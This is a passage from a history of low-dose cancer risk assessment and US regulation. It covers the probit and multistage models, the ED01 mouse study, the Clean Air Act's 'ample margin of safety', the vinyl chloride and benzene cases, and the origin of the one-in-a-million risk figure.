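In the top three rows, the curves differ by about one tumour in a group of 50 animals, far less than the variation due to chance. At a thousandth of the dose, they differ by a factor of about 700,000. A test on 1,000 animals at a hundredth of the dose could tell these two curves apart, since one predicts seven tumours and the other almost certainly none. But it could not distinguish the one-hit curve from another that matches it down to that dose and diverges at lower doses.

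Mantel and Bryan warned against using their procedure wherever there was "any suspicion" that the one-hit curve applied. This was a large exception, because geneticists already used one-hit reasoning for mutations and Lewis had extended it to leukaemia. The probit curve also lacked a biological basis. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a review for the British Food Standards Agency, cites the objection that no mechanistic model of cancer comes reasonably close to the probit curve.

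### The linearized multistage model

Statisticians turned multistage theory into a working procedure by multiplying out all the stages and fitting the resulting formula to the tumour counts:

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + … + q_k d^k))

Here q₀ represents the background, and none of the q's may be negative. Assessors want the extra risk, meaning the chance of a tumour at dose d in an animal that would not have had one anyway:

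extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

The background cancels out, and at low doses the extra risk is very close to q₁d. The other terms can affect how well the curve fits the laboratory data but hardly matter at the doses people receive.

Animal data constrain q₁ only weakly. The hypothetical chemical caused no tumours at 1 mg/kg a day and tumours in 10% of animals at 10 mg/kg a day, with 50 animals in each group and no tumours in the controls. If the formula stops at the squared term, the best fit has q₁ = 0, and the risk at 0.01 mg/kg a day is about 1 in 10 million. But the same data are compatible, at the 95% level, with a q₁ as high as about 0.016, which would make the risk about 1 in 6,000.

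The linearized multistage model uses this upper limit on q₁ as the slope. The model is linear at low doses even when the best-fitting curve has no linear term, because a test of ordinary size can never exclude one. The slope is therefore more a measure of how much risk the experiment could not rule out than an estimate of the risk.

The upper limit allows for chance variation in the tumour counts, but not for the possibility that the multistage formula is wrong. Idahosa-Taylor notes that the model assumes the chemical's effect adds to the background, which may not be true.

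### Adding to a process that already causes cancer

Crump and colleagues gave a general argument for that assumption. Most people exposed to a new carcinogen already have some chance of cancer from other causes. If the chemical speeds up a process that is already producing cancers, they argued, then a small dose adds risk in proportion to its size, whatever the shape of the dose-response curve at higher doses.

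They wrote the cancer rate at dose d as

I(d) = I₁ + H(D₀ + βd)

I₁ is the rate of cancers that arise through unrelated processes. D₀ is the background "dose", which combines everything already driving the process that the chemical affects, including other carcinogens and spontaneous accidents in cells. β converts the chemical's dose into the same units, and H is the curve that relates the total to the cancer rate. Over a short enough stretch, any smooth curve is nearly straight, so for small d

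I(d) ≈ I₁ + H(D₀) + βH′(D₀)d

where H′(D₀) is the slope of the curve at the background level. Unless that slope is zero, the added risk is proportional to d.

For example, suppose that the cancer rate rises with the square of the total dose and that the background dose is 1 unit. An extra 0.01 units raises the rate by about 2%, and an extra 0.001 units raises it by about 0.2%, so a tenth of the extra dose adds about a tenth of the risk. With no background dose, a tenth of the dose would add only a hundredth of the risk. The curve is the same in both cases, but the background dose puts people on a part of it that already slopes upward.

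The argument holds only if the chemical contributes to a process that already causes cancers. In support of this, Crump and colleagues observed that tumours thought to come from chemicals generally look the same as spontaneous ones, though they conceded that this did not prove a common mechanism. They also noted that about one in five Americans developed cancer, and thought that with so many cases, any given carcinogen must share a process with some of them. This is plausible, but the one in five figure covers cancers of every kind. The relevant number for a particular chemical is how many cancers already arise through the process it affects, and that could be small.

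They also argued that cancers start from single cells. Some women inherit two versions of an enzyme gene on the X chromosome, and their normal tissue is a mixture of cells that use one version or the other. Each of their tumours contains only one type, as expected if it grew from one cell. Any threshold would then be a property of the individual cell and would vary between cells. If the thresholds are spread over a range that includes the background dose, a small extra dose pushes a few more cells past theirs, and the response of the whole animal is roughly linear. The same holds if thresholds vary from person to person, an argument that a National Research Council committee took up again in 2009.

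Crump and colleagues acknowledged that the argument fails if the background dose lies below a threshold that applies to everyone. But then the process would cause no background cancers, so the chemical would not be adding to an existing source of cancer. A chemical that works through its own route is a more serious exception. In their general model, the response is linear unless every route the chemical affects includes at least two events that happen only when the chemical is present. They also set aside substances that act on whole tissues or organs, such as a diet that changes gut bacteria, because the analysis might not apply to them. They assumed that an extra dose never lowers the cancer rate, which supporters of hormesis would dispute.

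Even if the dose-response curve is linear at low doses, an assessor still needs to know how low the dose must be and how steep the line is. For the multistage model, Crump and colleagues calculated the largest error that could result from drawing a straight line between the control group and a test dose. If the test dose doubles the cancer rate, the line overstates the added risk at much lower doses by a factor of at most 1.44, however many stages there are. If the test dose raises the rate to 101 times the background, the line can overstate the added risk by a factor of almost 22. The line is least reliable for tumours that are very rare without the chemical. Their example was angiosarcoma, a rare cancer linked to vinyl chloride, but they added that the line would still be adequate if the chemical also caused common tumours, as reports suggested.

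They called the practical consequences "bleak". In an unusually good experiment, a substance might make up 10% of the animals' diet and the results might show an added risk below 1%. If risk is assumed to be proportional to dose, reducing it to 1 in 100 million requires a dose a million times lower, or 100 parts per billion of the diet. They expected real experiments to give limits below 10 or even 1 part per billion, too little for an additive to work. A company would therefore usually lose its product if a good test found a carcinogenic effect, which gave it a reason to sponsor bad tests.

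Mantel's procedure gave more workable limits, but Crump and colleagues replied that workable limits were no reason to believe the probit curve. They saw "no compelling reason" to insist on a risk as low as 1 in 100 million, and suggested allowing a substantially higher risk for particularly valuable substances. Federal agencies later widely used a risk of 1 in a million.

The argument for linearity is strong when a chemical is known to speed up a change that already leads to cancer in unexposed tissue. When nobody knows how a chemical works, the argument is still a good reason to presume that the dose-response is linear, but it doesn't prove that it is.

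### The ED01 study

In the 1970s the National Center for Toxicological Research (NCTR), a Food and Drug Administration laboratory in Arkansas, tried to observe more of the low-dose curve directly. It tested 2-acetylaminofluorene (2-AAF), a well-known laboratory carcinogen that causes liver and bladder tumours, in a study of about 24,000 female mice. The study was named ED01 after the effective dose that causes tumours in an extra 1% of animals.

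Even this experiment's target of 1% was far above the risks regulators cared about. If the laboratory had given all 24,000 mice the same dose and found no tumours, the 3/n rule would have excluded only risks above 1 in 8,000. But the laboratory had to divide the mice among several doses and periods of exposure.

The chemical produced different dose-response curves in the liver and bladder of the same mice. Liver tumours increased almost in a straight line with dose. Bladder tumours stayed close to the background level at the lower doses and then rose steeply, as they would if there were a threshold. This difference made it harder to choose one curve for all carcinogens.

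Additivity to background is one possible explanation. Untreated mice develop liver tumours more often than bladder tumours, so 2-AAF may have added to an existing process in the liver but started almost from nothing in the bladder. If so, the bladder curve could still slope upward at zero dose, but too gently for the experiment to distinguish it from a true threshold.

The curves also depended on when the researchers counted tumours. *Dose and time responses models for the incidence of bladder and liver neoplasms* (Farmer, Kodell and colleagues, 1980) combined data from mice killed on schedule with data from mice that had died or were dying, and fitted a separate probit curve for each tumour at each time interval with enough cases. A probit curve is flat at zero dose, so the paper could describe the liver tumours as well over the tested doses without assuming a straight line below them. *Analysis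 of life-shortening effects in female BALB/C mice fed 2-acetylaminofluorene* (Kodell, Farmer and colleagues, 1980) studied 4,320 of the mice that ate the chemical continuously. Mice with tumours caused by 2-AAF died sooner, and at 150 parts per million the chemical had a further toxic effect. Early deaths complicate the comparison between doses, since a mouse that dies of something else has less time to develop a tumour.

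NCTR's statisticians recommended a straight line for doses below the observed range. A task force of the Society of Toxicology rejected this, suspecting the statisticians of forcing a linear model onto data that did not fit one. The NCTR group denied this in 1983, explaining that an assessor could fit any suitable curve to the data and use the straight line only for lower doses. The task force had also suspected that 2-AAF protected mice against bladder tumours. The NCTR group attributed this to the task force's model, which predicted more bladder tumours in the control mice than had occurred. When the estimated background rate is too high, an ordinary tumour rate at a low dose looks like a protective effect.

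The argument started again in 2003, when the toxicologist W. J. Waddell claimed that the study showed clear thresholds for both organs. He plotted tumours against the number of molecules per kilogram of body weight on a logarithmic scale that started at a single molecule. His graphs were flat for about 19 tenfold steps and then rose steeply. But none of the doses given to the mice fell in the flat stretch, and a straight line through zero has the same shape on such a scale, because only a tenth of its rise occurs before the last tenfold step. Haseman (2003), in *Risk Assessment in Chemical Carcinogenesis*, wrote that Waddell's method "forces, rather than demonstrates, a threshold". This criticism seems to discredit the graphs as evidence of thresholds, though it does not prove that the bladder has no threshold.

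### What experiments could settle

Animal tests were good at comparing the potency of carcinogens. In the Carcinogenic Potency Database (CPDB), potency in rodents varies more than 100 million-fold across chemicals. Tests could also rule out some dose-response curves within the range of doses tested. For example, the ED01 study ruled out a straight line for its bladder data.

Using more animals extended that range only slowly. A much later experiment with 40,800 rainbow trout measured liver tumours down to about 2 extra cases per 10,000 fish, which is still 200 times a risk of 1 in a million. Few laboratories attempted anything similar. Idahosa-Taylor searched for animal evidence on low doses of DNA-damaging carcinogens and found 17 relevant papers covering ten chemicals, although one search alone had returned 3,717 papers.

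Experiments also showed that a straight line can understate risk. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice* (1981), Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik gave mice single doses of the carcinogen DMBA, then treated some with a promoter, a substance that encourages altered cells to grow into tumours. In the promoted mice, cutting the dose of DMBA by a factor of 30 reduced the effect only by a factor of 3, because even the lowest dose had nearly saturated the skin's response. A straight line from the higher doses to zero would have understated the risk of very low doses by a factor of ten or more. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik still thought a straight line reasonable for continuous exposure at doses that were not otherwise toxic, which is closer to how people are exposed to most carcinogens in the environment.

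No feasible experiment could count enough tumours to show whether a dose-response curve reaches zero at some dose or only comes close to it. Crump and colleagues thought it would be easier to test whether a chemical adds to a process that already causes cancer. They suggested testing chemicals in animal strains with high rates of spontaneous tumours, or together with a standard carcinogen, to see whether the effects combined. A positive result would support a straight line for that chemical in that species. It would not show how to convert an animal's dose into a human one, and they expected that conversion to cause a much larger error than the straight line.

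## 1970 to 1980: The Clean Air Act meets pollutants without a threshold

In 1970, while statisticians were still arguing about how to estimate risk at low doses, Congress ordered the EPA to limit the most dangerous air pollutants to levels that provided an "ample margin of safety". The provision did not mention cancer, but within a few years carcinogens had become its main subject.

### What section 112 required

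The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 separated widespread pollutants from a smaller group that Congress called hazardous. The EPA set national outdoor air standards for widespread pollutants, with an "adequate" margin of safety, and the states decided how to meet them. Section 112 required the agency to directly regulate the plants that emitted hazardous pollutants.

A hazardous air pollutant was one that, in the EPA Administrator's judgment, "may cause" or contribute to an increase in deaths or serious illness. The Administrator had to set each emission standard at a level that he judged would protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". The section contained no instruction to consider cost, unlike a neighbouring section on new plants.

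Once the EPA listed a pollutant as hazardous, it had 180 days to propose standards and another 180 to make them final, unless hearings showed that the pollutant was "clearly" not hazardous. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, which the agency could extend by up to two years. Any citizen could sue the EPA for missing a deadline. In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, a critique of the section, Graham sees such terms as Congress's attempt to take away discretion that earlier laws had left to expert agencies.

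### What Congress assumed about thresholds

The phrase "margin of safety" came from engineering. According to Thompson, in *Margin of Safety as a Risk-Management Concept in Environmental Legislation*, the earliest federal law still in force to use it was a 1969 mine safety act, which required mine hoists to have strong enough cables. An engineer can test cables until they break, measure how much they vary and choose a margin to cover the variation, but nobody can do the same with people and air pollution.

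In 1970 Edmund Muskie, the senator chiefly responsible for the Clean Air Act, asked John Middleton whether an air quality standard could be set at a "no-effects" level. Middleton, who ran the federal air pollution agency before the EPA existed, told the Senate that identifying such a level was "not only extremely difficult but very likely not possible". He suggested starting from the lowest level at which researchers had observed effects and setting the standard some distance below it. The size of that margin was "always debatable", he said, and some people favoured a factor of ten.

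Middleton was talking about standards for widespread pollutants, so his testimony is only indirect evidence about section 112. He also claimed only that nobody could identify a threshold, not that none exists. His method still relied on the assumption that a standard set somewhere below the levels with known effects would protect people. The Senate committee took the same view, writing that margins of safety were needed for "a reasonable degree of protection" against hazards that research had not yet found.

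For hazardous pollutants, the Senate at first wanted a much stricter rule. Its bill prohibited all emissions of substances that were dangerous even "in trace concentrations", unless evidence showed that a particular exception would be harmless. Cross (1986), in *Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act*, quotes Muskie's description of pollutants for which there was strong evidence that "any level" could have effects that "could not be tolerated". Some senators therefore foresaw pollutants with no tolerable level and were prepared to ban their emission, but they expected few such cases. The committee's report referred to "a limited number of pollutants" and named asbestos, cadmium, mercury and beryllium as candidates.

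The House bill had no separate section on hazardous pollutants. It barred new sources of extremely hazardous emissions but allowed exemptions, and it generally based limits on what was technically and economically feasible. House and Senate negotiators dropped both the Senate's prohibition and the House's feasibility language, and adopted the "ample margin of safety" requirement instead. According to a summary that Muskie gave the Senate, a plant might have to close if its emissions could not be controlled, and some standards might allow "no measurable emissions".

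Nobody in these debates seems to have asked what an ample margin would mean if dozens of common industrial chemicals had no safe level.

### Asbestos, the first test

The EPA listed asbestos in 1971 and set a standard in 1973, after the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, obtained a court order. The agency speculated that some levels of exposure carried no "detectable risk", but conceded that "these levels are not known". It considered banning emissions or asbestos itself, but rejected both because of the economic consequences and the difficulty of enforcement. Instead it limited visible emissions and told companies how to carry out certain operations.

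One of these rules required demolition contractors to wet old buildings before knocking them down, to keep asbestos fibres out of the air. The EPA suspended the requirement in freezing weather because workers slipped on the ice, and declared that the public would still have an ample margin of safety. The contractors argued that a building releases as much asbestos in winter as in summer, so if the margin was ample without wetting in winter, it was ample without wetting in summer too.

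A federal appeals court sided with the EPA in 1977, ruling that an "ample margin" could call for different control methods in different conditions. Thompson objected that the phrase now described the use of a control technique, no longer a measurable distance between the permitted level and a harmful one. This criticism seems right, since the agency had not identified a harmless level from which to measure the distance.

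### The vinyl chloride rule

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, recounts how companies hid early signs of the gas's toxicity from workers and regulators, then did the same with evidence that it caused angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, in workers.

The EPA proposed an emission standard for vinyl chloride in December 1975. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the agency's reasoning at length in a later ruling on the same standard, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The EPA called vinyl chloride "an apparent non-threshold pollutant". The agency could not establish a level without adverse effects because it lacked dose-response data and about twenty years could pass between first exposure and disease. For carcinogens in general, it said it would assume that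 no concentration in the air was completely free of risk, unless there was strong evidence to the contrary. The word "apparent" was accurate because the EPA was applying a policy and had not shown that every dose did harm.

The agency then described two ways of reading section 112.

- **Zero emissions.** Only a complete prohibition would give "absolute safety". The EPA considered this "neither desirable nor necessary", because it could close an entire industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions".
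- **Best available control technology.** The EPA could require the lowest emissions that the best available equipment could achieve. This reading applied only if the pollutant appeared to have no threshold, a ban would close much of an industry, and the cost of closure would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk.

The EPA chose control technology, which it described as the strictest possible policy short of banning emissions in every case.

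The final standard, issued in October 1976, was expected to cut emissions by 95%. Extrapolating from higher doses, the EPA estimated that each year of exposure among the 4.6 million people living around uncontrolled plants would cause from less than one to ten cases of liver angiosarcoma. It assumed an equal number of other cancers, for a total of less than one to twenty cases per year of exposure. The agency expected cases to fall at least in proportion to the concentration in the air, so the standard would leave at most about one case per year of exposure.

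Twenty cases a year among 4.6 million people is an average risk of about 4 in a million a year for each person, or 3 in 10,000 over a 70-year lifetime. After a 95% cut, the lifetime risk is about 1.5 in 100,000. These averages are based on the EPA's highest estimate, and people living next to a plant would face a higher risk than those several miles away.

The D.C. Circuit later pointed out that the EPA never said whether the remaining risk was significant, or how it related to an ample margin of safety. This was the rule's main weakness. The agency had estimated how many cancers its standard would allow, but had based the standard on what the available equipment could achieve. If the same equipment had left a hundred cases a year, the EPA's reasoning would have led to the same limit, unless the agency judged closing the plants worth the cost.

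Between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA also published interim guidelines for assessing suspected carcinogens. Their general starting point was the no-threshold assumption that "there is no such thing as a completely safe dose", and they covered the economic effects of regulation as well as health risks. The EPA was still relying on the guidelines in the mid-1980s.

The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the vinyl chloride standard and settled in 1977. Under the settlement, the EPA proposed to lower a limit of 10 parts per million to 5 for the plants subject to it, and to make zero emissions an eventual goal. The agency continued to insist that the original rule was lawful, and never adopted the tighter one. According to Reed (1986), in *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, the EPA had listed only seven pollutants by 1980 and regulated four, because listing a carcinogen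 set off short deadlines and might oblige the agency to ban its emissions.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

The EPA's difficulty came from three claims, each of which had something to support it:

- An emission standard for a hazardous pollutant must be safe.
- No dose of a carcinogen above zero is safe.
- Congress did not order whole industries to close.

If a standard must be safe and only zero is safe, the standard must be zero. The EPA said in 1979 that applying this rule to every pollutant without a threshold would require the country to stop generating electricity from coal or nuclear power, making steel and synthetic organic chemicals, refining or selling petroleum products, and mining or smelting almost any mineral. Congress seems unlikely to have intended this without discussing it. Muskie's summary had mentioned the closure of a plant, a much smaller consequence.

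At least one of the claims therefore had to give way, and there were four ways to do it.

The Environmental Defense Fund argued that section 112 required a standard based on health, and that only zero met this requirement for a pollutant without a threshold. This reading accepts that Congress ordered closures where necessary. For vinyl chloride, environmental groups made a less drastic proposal, asking the EPA to ban products that already had substitutes and phase out the rest as manufacturers developed alternatives. The agency replied that the available substitutes lacked useful properties, such as fire resistance, and might pose health risks of their own.

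The wording of the act gave the environmental groups a good argument that cost was irrelevant. Judge Skelly Wright made it in his partial dissent from *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), an earlier decision in the vinyl chloride case by a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit. Section 112 allowed the President to exempt a plant for two years if the necessary technology did not exist and national security required the plant to operate. Wright saw little point in such a narrow exemption if the Administrator could already consider feasibility when setting the standard.

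But regulators can ignore cost when setting a standard without setting it at zero. The Senate had passed a bill that would have prohibited emissions, but the final act left the prohibition out. Environmental groups were also more flexible in practice than EDF's legal position suggests. Reed reports that they would accept standards based on the best technology if the EPA listed many more carcinogens.

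The EPA's answer to pollutants without a threshold was to require the best technology. The majority in the 1986 decision defended this approach by arguing that a regulator who considers only health will always want to remove all uncertainty, and so will always choose zero. If Congress wanted the Administrator to use judgment, the majority reasoned, he needed some other consideration to guide it, and feasibility was an obvious one. The full court replaced this decision in 1987.

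Technology-based limits reduced emissions substantially without closing an industry. Regulators could base them on what engineers knew equipment achieved, even when toxicologists could not identify a harmless dose. The limits also avoided a public argument about how many cancers to allow. But the best equipment may leave a large risk at one plant and require heavy spending to remove a tiny risk at another, so if both results are called "safe," the word no longer indicates how much risk remains.

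Industry favoured redefining "safe" as acceptable risk, and argued for this in two forms. In the vinyl chloride rulemaking, companies asked the EPA to compare costs and benefits at each plant, which in effect treats a risk as acceptable when it costs too much to remove. The agency refused, saying that section 112 allowed it to consider costs "only to a very limited extent". By 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association was arguing that the EPA should exempt sources that posed no significant risk, whatever the cost of controlling them.

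The ordinary meaning of "safe" supports the argument about significant risk. People call a bridge safe without believing that it can never collapse, and the Supreme Court held in a 1980 workplace case that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, believed that nobody should die from air pollution, and objected that section 112 referred to an increase in mortality without requiring the increase to be significant. That phrase comes from the definition of a hazardous pollutant, so it is a better reason to list a pollutant than to set its limit at zero. A more serious difficulty was that Congress had given no figure for an acceptable risk, so the EPA would have to choose one.

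If vinyl chloride had a threshold, the EPA could have set a limit below it and called the difference a margin of safety. The agency had come closest to arguing that a carcinogen has a threshold when it speculated in 1973 about harmless levels of asbestos. Graham's account of the vinyl chloride rulemaking records industry's arguments about cost, but no attempt by companies to prove a threshold.

The EPA assumed that carcinogens had no threshold, but strong evidence could overturn that assumption. A manufacturer that proved a threshold could have been allowed some emissions without having to defend an acceptable number of cancers. But the animal tests of the time could not detect risks nearly as small as those at issue, so companies had a better chance of winning an argument about cost. The EPA did accept thresholds for some carcinogens decades later, once it had evidence about how they caused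 tumours.

### Whether the conflict was real

The claim that no dose above zero is safe was an assumption. An EPA Administrator could say, without contradicting himself, that a low level of a pollutant was probably harmless, that he could not prove it, and that the law required his judgment.

Whether it matters that the absence of a threshold was an assumption rather than a finding depends on who has the burden of proof. The Senate's bill would have prohibited emissions unless the evidence showed that allowing them would be harmless. Ignorance would then have been enough to require a ban, so the distinction would have made no practical difference. The final act required no such proof before the Administrator could allow emissions, so the conflict was less severe than it would have been under the Senate's bill.

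The three claims also conflict only if "safe" means "without risk". If it means "with an acceptably small risk", some doses above zero are safe even if the linear no-threshold model is exactly right, because a low enough dose will meet any risk limit above zero.

Redefining "safe" removes the contradiction but does not guarantee that every plant can stay open. On the EPA's highest estimate, the average neighbour of a vinyl chloride plant faced a lifetime risk of about 3 in 10,000. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take a cut of about two-thirds, which the 1976 standard easily exceeded. Reaching 1 in a million would take a cut of more than 99.6%, and the EPA said in 1985 that no technology had been shown to do significantly and consistently better than the existing standard. The agency might have had to close plants to meet the stricter target.

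## 1973 to 1996: From safe levels to numeric acceptable risk

In 1989 the EPA adopted two risk figures for air pollution, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The courts had already ruled that "safe" could include some risk but that the agency had to decide how much. The Clean Air Act contained neither figure. The 1 in a million figure came from a dispute about cattle drugs in the 1970s.

### A number for "no residue"

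Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a carcinogenic synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. The 1962 exception to the Delaney Clause, known as the DES proviso, allowed such drugs if a government-approved test found no residue in the meat. The FDA therefore had to decide how sensitive a test must be. No test can confirm that a residue is completely absent, so, as the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* points out, an agency that required such proof could never have applied the exception.

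The FDA decided to estimate the concentration of a drug at which the risk of cancer was small enough to ignore, then require a test that could detect that concentration. In July 1973 it proposed using Mantel and Bryan's procedure and their risk figure of 1 in 100 million. The agency called the resulting level "arbitrary but conservative", according to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of private research notes that quotes the official notices.

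The final rule of February 1977 raised the figure from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. Joseph Rodricks, an FDA scientist at the time, later credited the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer until 1975. The FDA explained its reasons in 1979, when it proposed the rule again. Many people had commented that the earlier figure was stricter than necessary, and the agency had come to agree that it was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health".

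The 1979 notice set two conditions for an acceptable risk. It should not significantly increase people's risk of cancer, and, within that limit, it should be as high as possible so that companies could sell the drugs and additives Congress had meant to allow. Outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted it was difficult to choose between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and said it had picked 1 in a million, the more cautious figure.

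To show how small 1 in a million was, the FDA noted that an average American had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year. The FDA's figure was a lifetime risk, and over 70 years the chance of dying in a car accident would be about 1 in 60, some 17,000 times as high. The comparison does not establish that the risk is acceptable, because drivers know about the danger and get something in return, while people who eat beef may not know that it contains a drug residue.

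Relaxing the target from a risk of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's probit curve with a slope of 1, compared with a hundredfold on a straight line. If none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the probit curve puts the dose for a risk of 1 in 100 million at 1/8,300 of the tested dose, while the straight line puts the dose for a risk of 1 in a million at 1/45,000. An agency that adopts the looser target and also switches to a straight line therefore makes its limit more than five times stricter.

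The rule became final again in December 1987. According to a later FDA account, a residue that an approved test can detect still legally counts as "no residue" if it is below the level corresponding to a risk of 1 in a million. The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, applies that figure to the test animals, and the FDA assumes that the same concentration in the human diet causes no significant increase in cancer.

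### A figure nobody could trace

In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly (1991) describes trying to find out where the figure of 1 in a million had come from. She called the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others. None of the agencies could cite a source. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed that people simply liked the phrase.

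Kelly traced the figure to Mantel and Bryan, whose work began with a food scare. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the government found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries and advised people not to buy them. The FDA's parent department then asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and at what levels, and the institute's director asked Mantel how many animals a safety test needed. Mantel had to define "safe" before he could answer, and he chose a risk of 1 in 100 million. When later asked how he had chosen that number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

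Kelly concluded that 1 in a million had no sound scientific, social or economic basis. This is a fair description of Mantel's original figure, which both Mantel and the FDA called arbitrary, but it is less fair to the FDA's revision, for which the agency gave policy reasons. Kelly also writes that there was virtually no public debate and that the FDA received only two comments. In its 1979 notice, however, the FDA mentioned "many comments" on the earlier figure. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the rulemaking, but there must have been some debate, because outsiders had suggested figures that differed by a factor of 5,000.

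Kelly is more persuasive about how other agencies used the number. The FDA had described 1 in a million as "essentially zero", meaning that risks below that level needed no further attention. Officials elsewhere began to treat it as the highest risk they could allow. Kelly compares this to deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is as good as stationary, then making one mile per hour the highway speed limit. The FDA contributed to the confusion, since its 1979 notice also called 1 in a million an "acceptable risk level".

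Kelly was mainly concerned about toxic waste sites, where she believed the figure had cost billions of dollars. The EPA's written policy was more flexible than the practice she criticised. A 1986 manual for Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, set a target risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The programme's 1990 rules set the range at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and used 1 in a million as a starting point for discussing each site. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the rules explained that a single strict figure would have ruled out too many clean-up methods before anyone could compare them. Even so, Kelly reports that the target risks in different EPA regulations for arsenic differed by a factor of a million.

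### The 1980 benzene ruling

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to avoid choosing a number for acceptable risk. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and tightened its workplace limit for benzene, a common industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, to the lowest level it considered feasible. Industry sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*.

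The Court struck down the new limit in 1980 because OSHA had not quantified the risk (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992, *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*). The plurality opinion, which had more support than any other but not a majority, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The plurality observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, even though both carry some risk. A workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to "a significant risk of harm", and OSHA had to show that such a risk existed before it could require employers to reduce it.

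The plurality illustrated "significant" with two examples, a risk so remote that it clearly did not qualify and one large enough that a reasonable person might well want to reduce it. The agency would have to use its own judgment in the very wide range between them.

The ruling left the no-threshold assumption in place but limited how agencies could use it. If every exposure carries some risk and any risk is enough to justify regulation, OSHA could order any employer to reduce any carcinogen to the lowest feasible level. The plurality doubted that Congress had meant to grant such "unprecedented power over American industry" without clearly saying so. After the ruling, an agency that assumed a straight line between dose and risk also had to estimate its slope, because the slope determines whether the risk at a given exposure is large or negligible.

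Some commentators saw the duty to show significant risk as a barrier to protecting workers, since an agency often lacks the data for a convincing estimate. The objection has some merit, because workers remain exposed to a chemical until someone studies it properly. William Ruckelshaus, who twice headed the EPA, described the courts' demand for risk estimates as a shotgun wedding between science and the law.

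### What agencies did in practice

Agencies were soon estimating risks routinely. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 federal decisions on whether to regulate, all made after someone had estimated the cancer risk. Quantitative estimates based on animal data played a part in decisions on only eight chemicals between 1976 and 1980, but in 53 decisions between 1981 and 1985.

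Travis and colleagues compared the risk to the most exposed person with what the agency did. Above a certain level, agencies always acted. Below a much lower level, they never did. Both levels were lower when more people were exposed:

| Lifetime risk to the most exposed person | Small population | Whole United States |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies always acted above about | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
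| Agencies never acted below about | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between the two risk levels, the decision depended mainly on cost. Agencies regulated only when it cost less than about $2 million per life saved, although Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals. Regulation cost less if manufacturers had a substitute for the substance, and more if plants already used the best available controls. Above the upper level, agencies acted regardless of cost.

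Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies had been, and proposed turning the pattern into explicit guidelines. Kelly later cited the review as evidence that the government's real standard was about 1 in 10,000. But a record of past decisions shows only which risks officials tolerated, not whether they were right to do so or whether the people exposed agreed.

The pattern was also recent. Travis and colleagues describe their combined analysis of public and workplace exposures as essentially a study of the Reagan administration, because only six of the decisions came before 1980. Until then, they write, regulators had generally agreed that the negligible level of risk was 1 in a million, however many people were exposed. All the decisions not to regulate larger risks to small populations came after 1983. This hundredfold change within a few years reflected differences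 between administrations over how much industry should spend to prevent a small number of deaths, rather than any discovery about cancer.

Travis and colleagues took the risk figures at face value, although the figures were upper limits. The estimate for saccharin was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the FDA said the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200. Two chemicals with the same official risk could therefore pose very different actual risks.

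### "Safe" first, cost second

In the 1987 vinyl chloride case, the full D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to air pollution. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the EPA had to ban all emissions if it could not identify a harmless level. The court disagreed, holding that Congress had given the Administrator discretion because the science was uncertain. It added that a straight line drawn from high doses indicates a risk at any dose, however low, only because of "the rules of arithmetic", even if nobody knows what happens at low doses. This understates the case for the line, since the argument from background cancers gives a biological reason for it. The court also rejected the EPA's reliance on the best available technology. The agency's lawyer had told the judges that if a carcinogen was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99 if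 a lower one was not feasible. The court ruled that the Administrator must first decide what risk is acceptable by considering health alone, and must choose zero if no level is acceptable. He may consider cost and feasibility only after that, when deciding how much further to reduce emissions to provide an ample margin of safety.

The vinyl chloride ruling forced the EPA to settle a long argument about benzene in outdoor air. The agency had listed benzene as a hazardous pollutant in 1977. Six successive Administrators worked on the problem, according to *Risk Assessment Methodologies*, an account EPA staff wrote for the National Academy of Sciences. In 1984 the agency withdrew a proposed standard for plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, because the risks were "too small to warrant Federal regulatory action", and environmentalists sued. After the vinyl chloride ruling,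 the EPA agreed to reconsider its benzene decisions.

Agency staff had trouble applying the court's test. The judges had repeated the Supreme Court's examples of risks that people accept, driving and breathing city air. But people drive to get to work, and they live in cities for the jobs and the company of others. If those benefits explain why the risks are acceptable, the examples do not help an agency that must consider only health.

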